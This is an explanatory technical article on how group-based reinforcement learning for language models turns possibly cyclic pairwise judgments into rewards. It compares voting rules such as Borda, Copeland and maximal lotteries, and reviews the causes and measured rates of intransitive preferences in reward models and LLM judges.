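# Intransitive Reward Models and the Voting Rules Inside Group-Based Reinforcement Learning

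## Preference models, group-based reinforcement learning and voting rules

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to shape a language model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Group-based reinforcement learning scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how well it did relative to the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) call such methods the default way to fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

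For arithmetic or code, the reward can come from checking the answer. For advice, essays or summaries, it usually comes from comparisons, in which a person or another model decides which of two responses is better. These comparisons may not produce a consistent ranking, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences that contain such a cycle are called intransitive. The training algorithm still needs a number for each response, so it needs a way to turn conflicting comparisons into numbers. Voting rules do this in elections, and scholars of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have argued since the eighteenth century about which rule does it best.

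### From comparisons to rewards

In the classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers then fit a model that predicts those marks. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey this step as a voting problem. Write r(y) for the reward of a response y. The widely used Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that y beats another response y′ as

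P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. If y's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them. Training maximizes the probability of the annotators' recorded choices by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(−gap)) over all pairs, where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the other's.

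The product is a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a single response and returns one number. Numbers always line up in order, so its preferences can never form a cycle, whatever the annotators thought. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7. Bradley–Terry then needs A to sit about 1.39 above B, and B about 0.85 above C. That puts A about 2.23 above C, and the formula predicts that A beats C nine times in ten. If the annotators actually lean towards C, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three figures, and the fit has to miss somewhere. (Under idealised conditions the compromise ranks responses by Borda's rule, one of the oldest voting methods.)

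A pairwise preference model takes two responses and returns the probability that the first is better. Its outputs for different pairs need not be consistent, so it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This lets it represent a real cycle, but it can also produce one by mistake. The model is often a language model that reads both responses and writes a judgment. According to *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward design for open-ended tasks, that judgment may be a label for the winner, a preference probability or a win-rate reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, call pairwise judging the de facto standard in reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and name Kimi K2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 as models whose developers used it.

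Nvidia's technical reports support the second example. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training a large language model to read a conversation and two candidate replies, reason about the strengths and weaknesses of both, and give each reply a helpfulness score and the pair a ranking score. The training data included each pair in both orders, to keep the judge from favouring a reply for its position. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes running a judge of this kind on every pair of rollouts (responses sampled from the model in training) for a prompt and combining the results into rewards. With K rollouts there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for a group of eight and 2,016 for a group of 64. Such a judge isn't quite a scalar reward model, even though it gives each reply its own helpfulness score, because that score can change with the other reply in the pair.

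Whether judging in pairs is more accurate than scoring one response at a time seems to depend on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o agreed with the human labels in the RewardBench test set 90.5% of the time when it chose between two responses and 88.0% when it scored each alone. The order reversed for Prometheus-2-7B, a much smaller judge, which reached 81.6% on another test set, MT-Bench, when it scored each response alone and only 33.4% when it chose between two without writing out its reasoning. Both models are now old, and the results may show only that comparing responses is harder for a judge than scoring them.

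A listwise judge sees all the candidates in one message and ranks them, or simply picks the best. Liu and colleagues use a simple conversion from rank to reward as one of their baselines. Number the positions from 0 for the best response to K − 1 for the worst, and set

reward = 1 − 2 × position / (K − 1)

With five responses, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, no matter how much the responses differ in quality. A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the judge's pairwise preferences do. The order in which a listwise judge ranks A and B may also depend on what else is in the message. A scalar reward model avoids this because it scores each response separately.

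### One training step

The best-known group-based algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO (proximal policy optimization), needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, which the algorithm uses to tell good results from ordinary ones. GRPO estimates the expected reward from the group's rewards instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves memory, because the developer doesn't have to keep the second network's weights loaded.

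In each step, the current model generates K rollouts for a prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question. A reward model, judge or checker then gives each rollout a reward. For example, a group of four rollouts might receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 0.5, from each reward to get group advantages of 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The original version also divides these by the group's standard deviation, about 0.255 here, which gives advantages of roughly 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18.

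Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, and the update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. To limit how far each batch moves the model, the algorithm clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability and penalizes drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation is optional. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) omits both this step and the drift penalty from all five of its training runs. The division does not change the order of rollouts within a group, since it scales every advantage by the same positive number, but it does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others. When a group's rewards barely differ, the division enlarges its advantages, so its best and worst rollouts count as much as those of a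 group with widely spread rewards.

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, is a close relative of GRPO. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought it to language models and credit the estimator to Kool and colleagues' work of 2019. It compares each rollout with the mean of the others:

advantage of rollout k = reward of k − mean reward of the other K − 1 rollouts

In the group of four, the best rollout scores 0.9 against an average of about 0.37 for its rivals, so its advantage is 0.53. The others get 0, −0.13 and −0.4. Each advantage is 4/3 of its mean-centred GRPO counterpart, and the ratio is K/(K − 1) for a group of K. Within a group, the two methods therefore update in the same direction and differ only in step size, as long as GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation.

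Leaving a rollout's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline from changing the average update. If the baseline does not depend on the rollout, its effects on different responses cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one. The baseline still reduces noise. For example, when every rollout for an easy prompt earns a high reward, subtracting the baseline keeps the algorithm from strongly reinforcing all of them. GRPO's group mean includes the rollout's own reward, but for ordinary rewards this only multiplies the average update by (K − 1)/K.

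That argument assumes that a rollout's reward depends on that rollout alone, which is true of a scalar reward model but not of a judge that compares rollouts with each other. With such a judge, each rollout affects the others' rewards, and Gao and colleagues prove that subtracting the group mean can then change the objective. A length penalty can also make rewards depend on the group. In one of the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs, the developers penalised very long responses only if their reward was at or below the group's mean.

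Subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward and dividing by the same positive number cannot change the order of the rollouts. The rewards already determine that order, so the system applies any voting rule when it converts judgments into rewards.

### Candidates and voters

An election needs candidates, voters and a rule for combining the votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to testing AI systems, with the systems as candidates and each task as a voter. In group-based training, the candidates are the K rollouts for one prompt. They are unusual candidates because the model being trained generates all of them, produces a new set at every step, and may well give the same answer several times in slightly different words. The outcome is also unusual, because each rollout gets a number instead of one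 being chosen as the winner, and the spacing of the numbers matters as well as their order.

Who the voters are depends on where the rewards come from. If the rewards come from a model trained on human comparisons, the voters are the annotators. Halpern and colleagues write the probability that y beats y′ as the share of the annotator population that prefers y, so a probability of 0.8 is an 80–20 vote. The annotators never see the rollouts. They compared other responses earlier, often on other prompts, and the reward model extrapolates from those comparisons to the rollouts. The standard interpretation of the Bradley–Terry formula treats disagreements among annotators as noise around a shared truth. Under the voting interpretation, some of the disagreement reflects real differences in preference, and the fitted reward determines whose preferences prevail.

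Reward criteria can also be voters. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as its example of objectives to optimise together, and each could rank the same rollouts differently. Lanctot and colleagues stress that voting on rankings removes the need to put different measures on a common scale. Training systems more often add up scores, so the result depends heavily on the weights. In the Nemotron 3.5 Super runs, the reward for tool use is the share of required criteria that the rollout met, minus a deduction for prohibited content. Most of the criteria there act as votes, but a few are close to vetoes. For example, an attempt to reach the environment's backend sets the reward to −0.25 outright.

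The remaining possibility is a single judge asked many times. A language model assigns probabilities to its possible verdicts, so repeated calls on the same pair behave like a panel whose members sometimes disagree. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of combining these verdicts. One takes the most likely verdict, which is a majority vote, and the other averages over all the verdicts, which preserves the size of the majority. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of their 120 test cases. They also asked about each pair in both orders, since a judge may favour whichever response comes first.

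A panel of this kind can be less diverse than its size suggests. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two responses, the average standard deviation of its verdicts on RewardBench fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further verdicts based on the same reasoning therefore add almost nothing, and new votes would have to come from new chains of reasoning.

### Four definitions and a worked example

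A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response in a pairwise majority comparison. It is the natural choice when it exists, but there may not be one. Three other notions always give an answer, using only the pairwise probabilities.

The Borda score of a response is its average probability of beating the other candidates. The Stanford chapter computes it from ballots. With m candidates, a voter gives m − 1 points to their first choice, m − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero. A voter's points for a response equal the number of candidates the voter ranks below it, so dividing the response's total points by the number of voters and by m − 1 gives the same average probability.

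The Copeland score counts the candidates a response beats, with half a point for a tie. A win by 51 to 49 counts as much as a win by 99 to 1.

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. It also has other names, including the von Neumann winner. The margin of one response over another is the probability that it wins their comparison minus the probability that it loses. A maximal lottery is an optimal strategy in a two-player game where each player chooses a distribution and draws a response from it, and the first player receives the margin of their response over the second player's. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a maximal lottery always exists, is almost always unique, and gives all its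 probability to the strict Condorcet winner if there is one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes it as a target for training language models.

The differences show up in the three-response example. A beats B with probability 0.8, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.6. Each response loses to one of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Copeland score | Maximal lottery |
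|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 | 1/3 |
| B | 0.2 | – | 0.7 | 0.45 | 1 | 1/6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.45 | 1 | 1/2 |

Borda's rule ranks A first because of its large win over B, although A loses the direct vote against C by 60 to 40. Copeland's rule produces a three-way tie because each response has one win and one loss. The two rules give different results only because Borda's uses the size of each majority. If every probability in the table is rounded to 0 or 1, as happens when a system keeps only the winner's label, all three average win rates become 0.5.

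The margins are 0.6 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. In this cycle, the maximal lottery has to break even against each response. Against A, it gains 0.2 when it draws C and loses 0.6 when it draws B, so C needs three times the probability of B. Against B, it gains 0.6 when it draws A and loses 0.4 when it draws C, so A needs two thirds of the probability of C. Since the probabilities sum to one, they are 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C. The largest share goes to C, which Borda's rule ties for last. Equal probabilities would not break even, because that mixture wins only 43% of the time against A, counting A against itself as half a win.

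The three probabilities in the example sum to 2.1, which is too high for a single panel of annotators who each rank A, B and C consistently. Each such annotator can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the panel's probabilities could sum to at most 2. The example fits a judge that compares each pair separately, or different groups of people labelling different pairs. A panel with consistent rankings can also produce a cycle, but a somewhat weaker one.

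The rules can also disagree when there is no cycle. Lanctot and colleagues construct a contest of three agents over five events in which agent C beats both rivals head to head, making it the Condorcet winner, but ties with A under Borda's rule. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), a paper on learning from pairwise comparisons, reports how often two rules gave overlapping winners across its preference matrices, counting every option with positive probability in the maximal lottery as a winner. Copeland's rule and the maximal lottery overlapped in 99.94% of the matrices, and Borda's rule and the maximal lottery in 77.66%. The options were ranking functions, not language-model responses, so the rates may not carry over. The higher overlap for Copeland's rule still makes sense, since it and the maximal lottery both select a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

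The mix of voters can matter as much as the voting rule. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two hypothetical groups of users comparing three models. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80 to 20. English-language users also prefer model 1 to model 3 by 80 to 20, while Spanish-language users prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same majority. Among Spanish-language users alone, the maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third. If English-language users supply a quarter of the votes, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 for models 1, 2 and 3. If they supply more than half, model 1 is a Condorcet winner and its probability is 1. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the mix of annotators, or the mix of prompts on which they vote, while keeping the same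 rule.

Three tests distinguish good voting rules from bad ones here. The test of irrelevant alternatives is whether adding another response to the group can change which of two existing responses ranks higher. The clone test is whether adding an exact or near copy of a response changes how the others fare. The manipulation test is whether voters can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. A rule is strategyproof if they never can.

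## What an intransitive preference is and what causes it

A judge with fixed opinions is transitive if it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Preference models and panels of annotators give probabilities instead of fixed opinions, so transitivity has stricter and looser definitions. A set of probabilities can contain no cycles and still not fit any Bradley–Terry reward.

### Weak and strong transitivity

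Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, test whether language models' choices between gambles meet this condition. They note that the condition is necessary and sufficient for there to be a score that orders the options the same way the pairwise majorities do. The three-response example violates it, because A beats C only 40% of the time.

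Strong stochastic transitivity also requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. If A beat C with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4 in the example, the cycle would disappear and A would become the Condorcet winner. But the new probabilities would still violate strong transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 80% of the time.

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a paper on how people choose between gambles, gives an equivalent condition, that whichever of two options does better against one rival must also do better against any other. In the changed example, B does better than A against C (0.7 to 0.6), although A beats B directly. The paper also cites a review of experiments on human choice that found little evidence that people violate the weak form and plenty that they violate the strong form. If annotators who compare responses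 behave similarly, counting only cycles will miss most of their inconsistency.

A Bradley–Terry reward imposes a stricter condition than strong transitivity. The probability must be 90%, as calculated earlier, so the reward could not reproduce 85%, even though 85% would satisfy strong transitivity.

### The loop test

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their rewards. Around a loop these differences cancel:

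(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

So if a Bradley–Terry reward fits the probabilities exactly, the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, also proves the converse, provided that no probability is exactly 0 or 1 and that a chain of comparisons connects all the responses. The reward can be constructed by setting one response's reward to zero and every other response's reward to the sum of the log-odds along any chain of comparisons from it to the first. The choice of chain doesn't matter, because two chains with different totals would form a loop with a nonzero sum. The reward is unique apart from an added constant.

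In the three-response example, the log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, which sum to 2.64 instead of 0. The version without a cycle also fails, with a sum of 1.83. A group of eight rollouts has 28 pairwise log-odds but only seven free reward differences, so the probabilities have to meet 21 independent conditions. A real judge would be very unlikely to meet them all exactly.

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use a weaker condition, which requires only that the response the majority prefers gets the higher reward, whatever formula links rewards to probabilities. If there are no ties, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the responses, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking meet the condition.

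Any cycle of more than three contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Checking every set of three is therefore enough to find out whether a group contains a cycle.

### What a scalar reward leaves out

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry reward whether or not the data pass the loop test. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Hodge decomposition to ranking problems. The decomposition shows what such a fit keeps and discards. It finds the scores whose differences are closest to the comparison data by least squares, leaving a cyclic part that no set of scores can express. The squared sizes of the two parts add up to the squared size of the data, so the cyclic part's share of that total indicates how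 far to trust the ranking.

With three responses and equally many comparisons of each pair, the cyclic part is simply the loop sum divided equally among the pairs. In the three-response example that is 0.88 per pair:

| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part | Actual probability | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
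| C over A | 0.41 | −0.47 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The cyclic part accounts for 83% of the total squared log-odds. The score part puts C very slightly above B, while the exact Bradley–Terry fit scores them equally. The score part and the fit agree closely only when all the probabilities are near one half.

Xing shows how much the cyclic part worsens prediction. When preference probabilities are near one half, the best scalar reward's average log loss (the quantity that Bradley–Terry training minimizes) exceeds the lowest possible by about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic part. In the example, this approximation gives 0.097, and the exact figure is 0.085. Log loss is 0.693 for a coin flip, 0.680 for the best scalar reward, and 0.595 for the true probabilities, so the reward achieves only about 14% of the possible improvement over a coin flip. If the task is to name the winner of each comparison,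 predicting the true majority's choice is right 70% of the time, and using the best scalar reward is right 57% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues further divide the cyclic part into a local part that runs around triangles and a global part that appears only in longer loops. The global part can arise only when some pairs have no comparisons, so it vanishes if a judge compares every pair in a group. When cycles are mostly local, a ranking is reliable on a coarse scale but not on a fine one. In their example, a panel of gourmets can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all of them prefer the second set to the first. Rollouts for one prompt come from the same model and are often close in quality, so they may be especially prone to local cycles.

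A reward model can also miss a cycle because it fails to tell responses apart. The model first converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and two responses with the same embedding get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the excess log loss into an embedding loss, which comes from differences the embedding misses, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can express. They prove that

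excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ × [ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ))]² × P

Here e is the mean squared error that the embedding introduces into the win probabilities. P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least ½ + δ, with each cycle weighted by p(1 − p) for its most lopsided pair. The bound applies to rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than the probabilities visible through the embedding. A finer embedding reduces e but can expose more cycles.

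The bound is loose. For the three-response example, with an embedding that separates all three responses and δ = 0.1, it guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.003, while the actual excess loss is 0.057. The 0.057 is lower than the 0.085 above because Dong and colleagues also count comparisons of a response with itself.

They also report that, in tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and other data, the total excess loss was often lowest for embeddings of intermediate size. This could be due to incomplete fitting, or to larger embeddings losing some distinctions that smaller ones make. Cycles alone can't explain it, because a larger embedding that keeps all those distinctions allows every reward the smaller one allows, so the best attainable loss cannot rise.

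### Five causes

People whose individual preferences are consistent can still produce a cycle as a group when they disagree, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. For example, one voter ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, and the log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.08. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. The three majority shares add up to 2, the most that consistent voters can reach, so disagreement alone cannot produce a cycle of three in which every majority exceeds two thirds.

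A single judge who uses several criteria can also have cyclic preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, credit this observation to May (1954) and illustrate it with a rule that prefers whichever option is better on two features out of three. Suppose the features are accuracy, clarity and brevity, and each ranks the responses as a different one of the three voters did. A judge who follows the rule always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the cycle requires neither randomness nor disagreement between people. Adding up scores for the three criteria instead would prevent the cycle, because each response would have a single total.

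Two criteria are enough to cause a cycle if the judge ignores small differences. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, describe people who consider one attribute at a time and stop at the first on which the options differ sufficiently. Suppose A, B and C score 10, 9 and 8 for accuracy, and C is the shortest and A the longest. The judge goes by accuracy if the scores differ by at least 2, and by brevity otherwise. The judge then prefers B to A and C to B for brevity, but A to C for accuracy. Preferences based on several criteria can also violate the Bradley–Terry formula without forming a cycle. According to *Scaling preferences using probabilistic choice models*, the formula's assumptions can fail when options differ on several dimensions or when some of them form a group of similar items.

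Uneven attention is a less obvious cause of inconsistency. In Xing's model, a person's verdict on a pair follows

log-odds = default + attention × true difference in value

The default covers anything that favours one side regardless of value, such as its position. Attention is higher when the relevant difference is easier to notice. An even split may therefore mean that two responses are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw most people miss. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, it only rescales the rewards. If attention varies between pairs, the log-odds generally fail the loop test. Without defaults, though, every majority still favours the better response, so uneven attention alone cannot create a cycle.

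It can still lead to the wrong ranking. Xing constructs an example in which A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. People can easily see the difference between B and C, but not A's advantages. In one version, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, so the majority prefers the better option in every pair. But a Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. The fitted reward predicts that B beats A 53% of the time. More data of the same kind would make the developers more confident in the wrong order.

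Position bias can create a cycle among responses that the judge considers equal. Suppose a judge picks the first response 60% of the time. If the system shows A before B, B before C and C before A, each response beats the next by 60 to 40. Showing A before B and C, and B before C, instead produces the ranking A, B, C, which is also wrong but has no cycle. Asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes the bias if it is constant.

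A preference for longer answers or a familiar format depends on the response itself, not on its position in the pair. It can therefore act like an addition to the response's reward. When it does, it cancels around every loop, so a badly biased judge can still pass the loop test.

Noise is the simplest cause. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks the winner of each pair at random, two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles, so a quarter of such triples will form a cycle on average. More votes per pair help only if there are real differences to detect. Suppose preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and A beats B 70% of the time, as B does C. With one vote per pair, a cycle appears about 15% of the time. Taking the majority of nine votes per pair reduces this to about 1.5%.

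### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to swap the order of the responses. If a cycle disappears after the swap, position bias caused it. To check for noise, developers can look at the direction of the cycles. If a Bradley–Terry reward is correct and each pair gets one independent verdict, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is as likely as its reverse. In the three-response example, it is 14 times as likely (34% against 2%), which is again the product of the odds, so noise around a scalar reward would not explain the difference.

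To check whether disagreement is a sufficient explanation, Song and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any mixture of consistent rankings:

P(A beats B) + P(B beats C) − P(A beats C) ≤ 1

This inequality restates the limit of 2 on the sum of the three majorities in a cycle. The three-response example gives 1.1, so neither disagreement nor random slips by consistent rankers can explain its cycle. The inequality and weak transitivity are separate tests. Condorcet's three voters give exactly 1, which satisfies the inequality, but they violate weak transitivity. Preferences can also violate the inequality without forming a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, the sum is 1.2. With up to five options, checking the inequality for every triple in every order is enough to decide whether a mixture of rankings fits.

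The same test can be applied to one person's repeated choices. Someone who changes their mind does not necessarily have intransitive preferences, since they may hold different consistent rankings at different times. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes such a case. The researchers asked people with damage to part of the frontal lobe to choose between every pair of five items 15 times.

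Cruder measures can exaggerate intransitivity. Brown and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people chose between lotteries, with 20 repetitions of each pair. The original study used a numerical index and classified 18 of the 30 as intransitive. In the reanalysis, models that allow intransitivity fitted best for only seven of the 30. A mixture of consistent rankings fitted best for six, and a single ranking with noisy responses fitted best for eight. The data were inconclusive for the other nine. A study that reports a rate of intransitive judges without modelling noise may overstate it in the same way.

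Attention is the hardest cause to identify. Xing proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate true value, attention and defaults. If the defaults can differ between pairs, any set of true values fits any data. Response times may help. In data from 25 people who made 31,854 judgments about the angles of bars, the choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but responses averaged 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, so timing may not work as well for annotators.

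### How likely cycles are in theory

Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator has a consistent ranking of all n responses, drawn at random and independently of the other annotators' rankings. In the simplest version, called impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. With three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle is then at least 1 − c₁exp(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result is about a growing number of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as being about a growing pool of annotators.

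Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Under impartial culture, triples with no response in common are independent, so each adds another chance of a cycle. A group of eight responses contains two such triples, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 11%. A group of 64 contains 21, which raises it to at least 70%.

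A group can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. In their random model, Condorcet winners also become rare as n grows, but much more slowly, at a rate of roughly 1/√n with three annotators.

Real annotators' rankings are correlated because annotators tend to agree that a correct answer beats a wrong one. Liu, Long and colleagues themselves call impartial culture strong and potentially unrealistic. Their more general result uses the Luce model, which gives each response a positive weight. An annotator picks a favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then ranks the remaining responses the same way, one at a time. Cycles still become almost certain as n grows, provided the weights stay within fixed limits.

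But shared standards make cycles much rarer in small groups. With three annotators and weights of 4, 2 and 1, the probability of a cycle among three responses falls from 5.6% to 2.5%. It is 0.3% with weights of 16, 4 and 1, where annotators agree 80% of the time on neighbouring responses.

A more basic limitation of the Luce result as an argument against reward models is that a scalar reward fits the whole population perfectly. In the Luce model, the probability that an annotator ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. The cycles arise only because a fixed panel is a small sample of the population. They are real if the panel members are the only people whose preferences count, but they are sampling error if the panel stands in for a larger public,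 as annotators usually do.

The Luce model also leaves out groups of people with different tastes, which make lasting cycles possible. If a population contains three equal groups with the rankings of Condorcet's three voters, hiring more annotators will only confirm the cycle. For three responses, Liu, Long and colleagues drew random mixtures of the six possible rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them. Real populations are not random mixtures either, so this figure is no better as a forecast. Cycles can occur even when every annotator is rational, but we have to measure how often they do.

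### Error or information

Researchers disagree about whether to remove cycles or preserve them. One reason to treat cycles as errors is that they make a person easy to exploit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, ending up with the original item and less money. Song and colleagues define a rational decision-maker as one whose preferences a utility function can represent, which excludes cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues rule out cycles within an individual's preferences because nobody could align a model with even that one person.

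Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that cycles may be an inherent feature of the data rather than a result of error or noise, especially when many people or several criteria are involved. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, go further and describe models that assume transitivity as potentially misspecified when voters differ. They propose computing a maximal lottery (with an added term to make it unique) for each context, such as a prompt, task or user group, and treating every option with positive probability as a winner. Separating contexts may also remove some cycles, since pooling groups that each have consistent preferences can create a cycle.

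Both positions are right about some causes. A cycle that disappears when the responses swap places isn't worth preserving. Xing also finds a cyclic component beyond sampling noise in human votes on the Chatbot Arena website, but cautions that a model can reproduce people's cyclic choices accurately and still misjudge what they would prefer after careful thought. But discarding the cyclic part isn't neutral either, because a Bradley–Terry fit does this when it ranks B above A in Xing's example.

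Cycles are also a poor measure of disagreement. If 60% of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A, they disagree deeply but produce no cycle, while the judge who counts criteria produces a cycle without any disagreement. The case for treating cycles as errors seems stronger for a single language-model judge, at least until order swaps and repeated calls have ruled out bias and noise. For a panel whose members each rank consistently, the cycle accurately records their preferences, and any rule that turns it into rewards has to overrule some majority.

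## How often judges, reward models and human votes produce cycles

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) made an early measurement of how often LLM judges give inconsistent preferences. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged pairs of responses from 20 models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the four resulting probabilities. For a given triple of models, GPT-4-Turbo's three preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8% of the instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23%.

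Most of these inconsistencies were not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Three comparisons that can each end in a win, a loss or a tie have 27 possible outcomes, and 14 of these break transitivity. Only two of the 14 are cycles. The other 12 involve at least one tie, as when A beats B and B beats C but A ties with C. Exact ties are very rare, so removing the tie band leaves something close to a count of true cycles:

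| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Top two close, third far behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

For comparison, a judge that picked every winner at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on two of the 805 instructions when the models were far apart in quality and on 23 when they were close. Each row covers a single triple of models, but Xu and colleagues also found that inconsistencies were most common among closely matched models when they examined all 1,140 triples. The last row is probably the best guide to rollouts, which are often close in quality.

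The tie band also explains most of the difference between the two judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly preferred the response in a particular position, so averaging the two orders left many of its preferences close to one half. Without the band, it produced fewer cycles than GPT-4-Turbo on two of the four triples. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined the remaining differences. Such biases need not create cycles, so a low cycle rate is not evidence of a good judge.

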